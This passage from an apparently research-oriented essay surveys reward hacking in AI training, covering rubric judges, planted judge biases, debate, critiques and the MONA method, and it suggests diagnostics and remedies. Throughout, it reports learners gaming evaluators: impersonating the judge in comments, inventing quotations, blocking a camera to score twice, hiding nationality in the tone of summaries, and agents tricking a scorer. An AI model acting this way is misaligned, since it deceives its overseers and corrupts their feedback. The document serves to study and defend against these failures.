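Selection can also happen outside the developer's training software. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, consider users who publish the outputs they like, which then end up in the training data of the next model. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if somebody keeps output $y$ and 0 if not. A basic form of reinforcement learning with this reward makes the update

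$$\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{kept}} \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is what a developer gets by training the model to imitate the kept outputs. Publishing therefore works as a reward, though nobody wrote that reward down or checked it against the model's safety training. In one experiment, a program kept only correct solutions to planning puzzles. After five generations, a small model solved nearly three times as many puzzles in two domains and five times as many in a third. Because a program that recognises correct plans is a good selector, the experiment shows how strong the process can be, but not that users' choices push it in a bad direction.

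In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models an undesirable trait, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When models simply learned to imitate those outputs, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs that used documents instead of chat, only 12 showed a clear increase in the trait.

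For preference training, Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's answers as the winners and the original model's answers as the losers, as if users always preferred the latest version. Traits could grow until they reached an extreme when each cycle continued from the previous model. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly eliminated this growth, and in the one configuration where traits still grew, they stopped growing after the second cycle.

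The difference between imitation and preference training is consistent with the idea that selection produces the trait. The imitation runs kept every output regardless of quality, so nothing favoured the trait. But Roe and colleagues built the preference for newer answers into the experiment and did not change what anyone wanted, so the preference-training cell for repeated rounds remains "predicted". Changing that entry would require following the same raters through several rounds and showing that a learner gained from a change in what they wanted.

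Hahm and colleagues also started each of their five rounds from the original model. This and the shortage of informative pairs may both have helped slow the spread of "AI".

### How far a training judge can drift from better ones

Many developers now replace human raters with a language model that judges answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Each question has its own rubric, which for a medical question might include naming a particular risk or advising a visit to a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of that reward a better judge would not have given.

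Researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers by the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected.

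| Training judge | Rejected share, medical | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is more informative than the level, because a careless judge credits some criteria by accident at one check and not at the next, and these accidents count as new credits. They would also make up a growing share of new credits once real improvement slowed, but because they come and go, they would not keep raising the total reward. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward climbed while the reference judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

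The judge made three kinds of error in similar numbers: it gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, and accepted a related claim in place of the required one. In each case it was wrong about what the answer contained, so these are errors on the belief route. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

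*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the two scores during training, using questions held out of the training set. The training judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. The stronger judge's score then declined while the training judge's kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

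Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without bending it. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. They attribute the pattern to the rubric, which stays the same while the model learns to exploit it. If "well organised" appears in the criteria for thousands of questions, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted list earns that credit each time.

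Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward worse answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with GPT-OSS-120B, the three reference judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% covered errors or unwanted content. This failure lies outside the four routes because the judge was neither misinformed nor changed. It applied the rubrics correctly, but they left out much of what makes an answer good.

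### Planted weaknesses

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a learner has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time to the judging. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained a small model with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

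The model exploited the weakness in six of the eight settings. It never adopted blessings in the instruction-following setting or the special format in the health-question setting, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. The table shows when each exploit became clear and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

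| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the model found a weakness sooner if the feature that earned the bonus already tended to accompany good work. A plausible reason is that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work, much as it spread the word "AI", so the model encounters the bonus more often. However, the model exploited only three weaknesses per task, and the order doesn't hold perfectly across the two tasks.

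Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model that learned it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Self-praise appeared only after step 400 on both tasks, so a run that ended there would have missed it. Since the researchers wrote the bonus themselves, the experiment shows that a learner can find such a weakness, but not how strongly ordinary judges reward self-praise.

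### Routes that depend on memory

An automated judge that marks each answer in a fresh session always starts from the same weights and instructions. It cannot carry over fatigue, boredom or a good mood from earlier answers, or acquire a taste from months of attractive reports. This rules out the preference route and the part of the state route that runs from one judgment to the next. Flattery or length may still sway the judge while it reads a single answer, but the effect ends with that judgment. Correcting the judge's reading of the answer would remove the effect, so I count such cases under belief.

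The judge regains a memory if the developer lets it see its earlier marks or retrains it on the learner's recent answers. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a learner and a judge that adapt to each other may come to share blind spots instead of removing them. A learner could then gain from shifting the judge's standards, and the preference cell in the last row would change to "predicted".

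The collection cell in that row depends on what the developer does with answers that the judge cannot score. If the developer counts them as failures, the learner gains nothing by producing them. If the developer discards them, the learner can avoid bad marks by producing them, as the mathematics model did, but nobody has yet shown this with written criteria.

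## Which remedies work against which routes

Most remedies work only against particular routes. For example, counting an answer as a failure when the judge cannot mark it does not help if she misreads the answers she can mark. Some remedies also make another route more rewarding.

| Remedy | Belief | Preference | State | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the evaluator more | Helps | No effect | Can harm | No effect |
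| Critiques and debate | Helps if the critic is good | No effect | Mixed | No effect |
| Hindsight feedback | Helps | Can harm | Mixed | Can harm |
| Frozen reward model | Keeps old errors | Helps | Keeps old shifts | Keeps old skew |
| Fresh evaluators | No effect | Helps | Partly helps | Mixed |
| Short horizon with far-sighted approval | Later effects only | Helps | Later effects only | Later effects only |
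| Decoupled approval | Little effect | Partly helps | Helps if all ratings shift equally | Partly helps |
| Breaks, shuffled order, repeat ratings | Slight help | Can detect it | Helps | No effect |
| Complete records | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |

Most entries follow from how the routes work. Experiments support only some of them, nearly all in the belief column.

### Side effects on the other routes

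Extra evidence helps an evaluator who has misjudged an outcome, as the white lines helped those judging the robot hand. Those lines took no time to read, but the full log of an agent's work might take hours, and a tired reader may skip the part that matters. Evidence also won't undo a change in what the evaluator wants.

Hindsight feedback lets an evaluator see what happened after someone followed the learner's advice. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility by preferences that stay fixed, so their theory does not cover a learner that changes those preferences. Waiting for a real outcome gives a passing mood time to fade, but a simulated outcome can appear within seconds, before the mood has faded. Waiting also gives unhappy customers time to leave without submitting a rating.

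Freezing a reward model prevents new influence on it but leaves its existing faults in place. Evaluators who have never used the system don't have any tastes it may have given its regular users, but they can still believe a false claim or be tired out by a long answer. Using them also changes who gives feedback, so a developer has to check that they resemble the users.

In decoupled approval, the evaluator rates an action other than the one the learner takes. This cancels the effect of a good mood that raises all ratings equally. It also removes the learner's reward for changing the evaluator's tastes or replacing her, but if either happens anyway, training follows the new tastes. The evaluator can still misjudge the action she is asked to rate.

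Breaks and repeat ratings mainly address the state route, though rested raters may also catch more errors. Other checks depend on complete records, although the records don't improve any single judgment.

### Critiques and debate

A critique is a second model's account of what is wrong with an answer. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and an evaluator decides between them. Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

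*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

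The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Two other groups read debates before discussing them and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views, while advice from one model lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

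In Carro and colleagues' comparison group, the single model had to defend the false statement half the time. An assistant that chooses its own answers is usually right more often, so trusting it works better. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people knew that the model was usually but not always right. Reading its arguments for both answers helped them when it was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

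When the judges are AI models, the results depend heavily on which models are used. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

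Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique may be enough. A single critique is also less tiring for a human rater to read than a full debate. Carro and colleagues' debates could run to 600 words per question, even with a limit of 100 words per turn.

These experiments tested whether debate improves judgments, but training a learner on those judgments rewards it for exploiting their weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics problems as both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

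| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, but fell as training continued without one. This matters for tasks where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

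The critic is also a learner that can gain reward by misleading the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues may have found no such benefit because they had not trained their critics to win.

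The kind of help people get also matters when they do the judging. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from AI answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the raters search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%.

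Showing raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The quotations also stopped helping as raters gained practice, and by then the more leading kinds of help were doing harm. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help is useful.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A critic can examine one answer at a time, but a learner may also gain from a series of steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores step $i$ by its own reward and all later ones, which may count for less the further away they are:

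$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA scores the step by only two terms:

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

The learner is trained on the immediate reward for each step and on an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what the step leads to. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

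The approval term corrects a weakness of simple short-horizon training. In the headline example, an overseer who expects clickbait to lose tomorrow's 2 points can subtract them from today's 3, so clickbait scores 1 and the honest headline scores 2.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the task.

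Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.09 points from the checker. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.69 points and trivial tests with 1.09. MONA credits both with 0.09, so it doesn't reward the learner for switching to trivial tests. It doesn't favor thorough tests either, unless the checker starts to reward coverage.

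In the experiment, training with MONA produced programs that earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests kept out of training. The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use.

In a smaller simulation, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with another box and then score twice. Using the original team's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. With MONA, it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

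That result relied on perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with approval from a simple trained model. The best run still had no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

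Even when approval is good, MONA prevents a learner from discovering a plan whose value surprises its overseer, such as move 37, which the Go-playing system AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time. That advice looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to trick an evaluation's scorer.

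MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The bridge report still gets a 7 immediately if it contains the false claim about the engineer. In the programming task, the learner could, in a single step, write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the listed answers. Smaller steps are easier to check, but a false sentence already fits within one small step. A developer would therefore need MONA against gradual schemes and a critic or better evidence against immediate ones.

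### When remedies conflict

Longer inspection reveals more errors but tires the rater. Suppose undetected errors in the bridge report initially add 3 undeserved points to its score, and every ten minutes of reading halves this amount. Fatigue also makes the rater half a point more lenient every ten minutes.

| Minutes of reading | Points from missed errors | Points from fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
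| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.88 |

Twenty minutes of reading is best here, because after that fatigue adds more error than further reading removes. Dividing the report among several rested raters would avoid this trade-off, as long as someone checks that the parts agree.

Training the learner to write shorter answers also saves the raters effort, but it can make the learner more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a small model for length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend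 to score confident answers higher.

Side-by-side comparisons have a similar drawback. They cancel out the effect of an evaluator's good mood when it raises both answers' scores equally. But when Kenton and colleagues had their AI judge compare two solutions, the learner found the judge's weaknesses faster than when the judge evaluated one solution at a time.

Having Bob judge the outcome in hindsight doesn't protect his original preferences, since he would judge it with his new tastes. People who have never used the recommender could judge it instead, but they don't know what he wanted before. His own earlier statements may be a better guide, but relying on them risks locking in his old views.

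Hindsight can also undermine MONA. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary. In the data they constructed, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, while MONA did not. The researchers then based approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden signals returned because the frozen copy responded to them.

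Hindsight is safer when the learner can't influence how the outcome comes about, as with the television's resolution.

Refitting a frozen reward model on regular users' feedback can correct its old mistakes but also exposes it to new influence. One compromise is to accept a correction only if fresh evaluators who see the same facts also make it. They would probably lower their marks after learning that no engineer had confirmed the measurements, but they would have no reason to share a regular reader's acquired taste for polish.

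Filtering out inconsistent raters changes whose preferences count. Suppose 70 raters prefer brief answers and 30 prefer detailed ones. If a consistency test removes 10% of the first group and half of the second, perhaps because the second group works at night and is tired, the share who prefer detail falls from 30% to 19%. Weighting the remaining raters to match each group's original share would restore the balance, if the developer knows which groups matter. Letting the raters rest and testing them again might make removal unnecessary.

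Keeping only confident judgments raises the same problem. Carro and colleagues' participants were right in 75.0% of the judgments they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, compared with 61.3% of all their judgments. But only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. If training used such a filter, a learner could avoid bad marks by leaving its evaluators unsure, much as Composer avoided them with broken tool calls.

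### Diagnosing a rise in approval

Suppose a company's assistant writes reports, and its approval rate rises from 60% to 72% after several rounds of training, but experts who check a random sample of the reports find no improvement in accuracy.

The company first counts how many reports users rated. They rated all 1,000 of the old version's reports and approved 600, or 60%. They rated only 900 of the new version's 1,000 reports and approved 648, which gives the 72%. When the company asks about the missing 100, users approve two. True approval is therefore 65%, and 7 points of the 12-point gain came from missing ratings.

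To explain the other 5 points, the company asks the same users to rate some old reports again, both immediately after reading new ones and after a rest. Their ratings haven't changed, so a lasting change of taste or a general good mood is unlikely to be the cause. The company then gives a random half of the users a list of the false claims in each report they rate. Among users without the list, 60% approve of the old version's reports and 65% approve of the new version's, but among users with the list, 60% approve of each. The new version's extra approval came from false claims that users missed.

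| Check | Result here | Route | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up missing ratings | Approval falls by 7 points | Collection | Score every report, including failures |
| Re-mark old reports after a rest | No change | Not preference | None; a lasting change would call for fresh evaluators |
| Re-mark old reports the same day | No change | Not a general mood | None; a temporary change would call for breaks or decoupled approval |
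| Reveal the false claims | Approval falls by 5 points | Belief | Show sources or add a critic |

If approval had stayed at 72% through every check, the experts' measure might have been too narrow. Users may value clarity or a helpful tone, which a test of accuracy would miss.

Before adding a critic, the company should check that it finds errors the users miss and that users verify its objections. After retraining, it should repeat the checks on the new model's own reports. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can look the same whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or made the model worse. They recommend also tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in what the retrained model writes.
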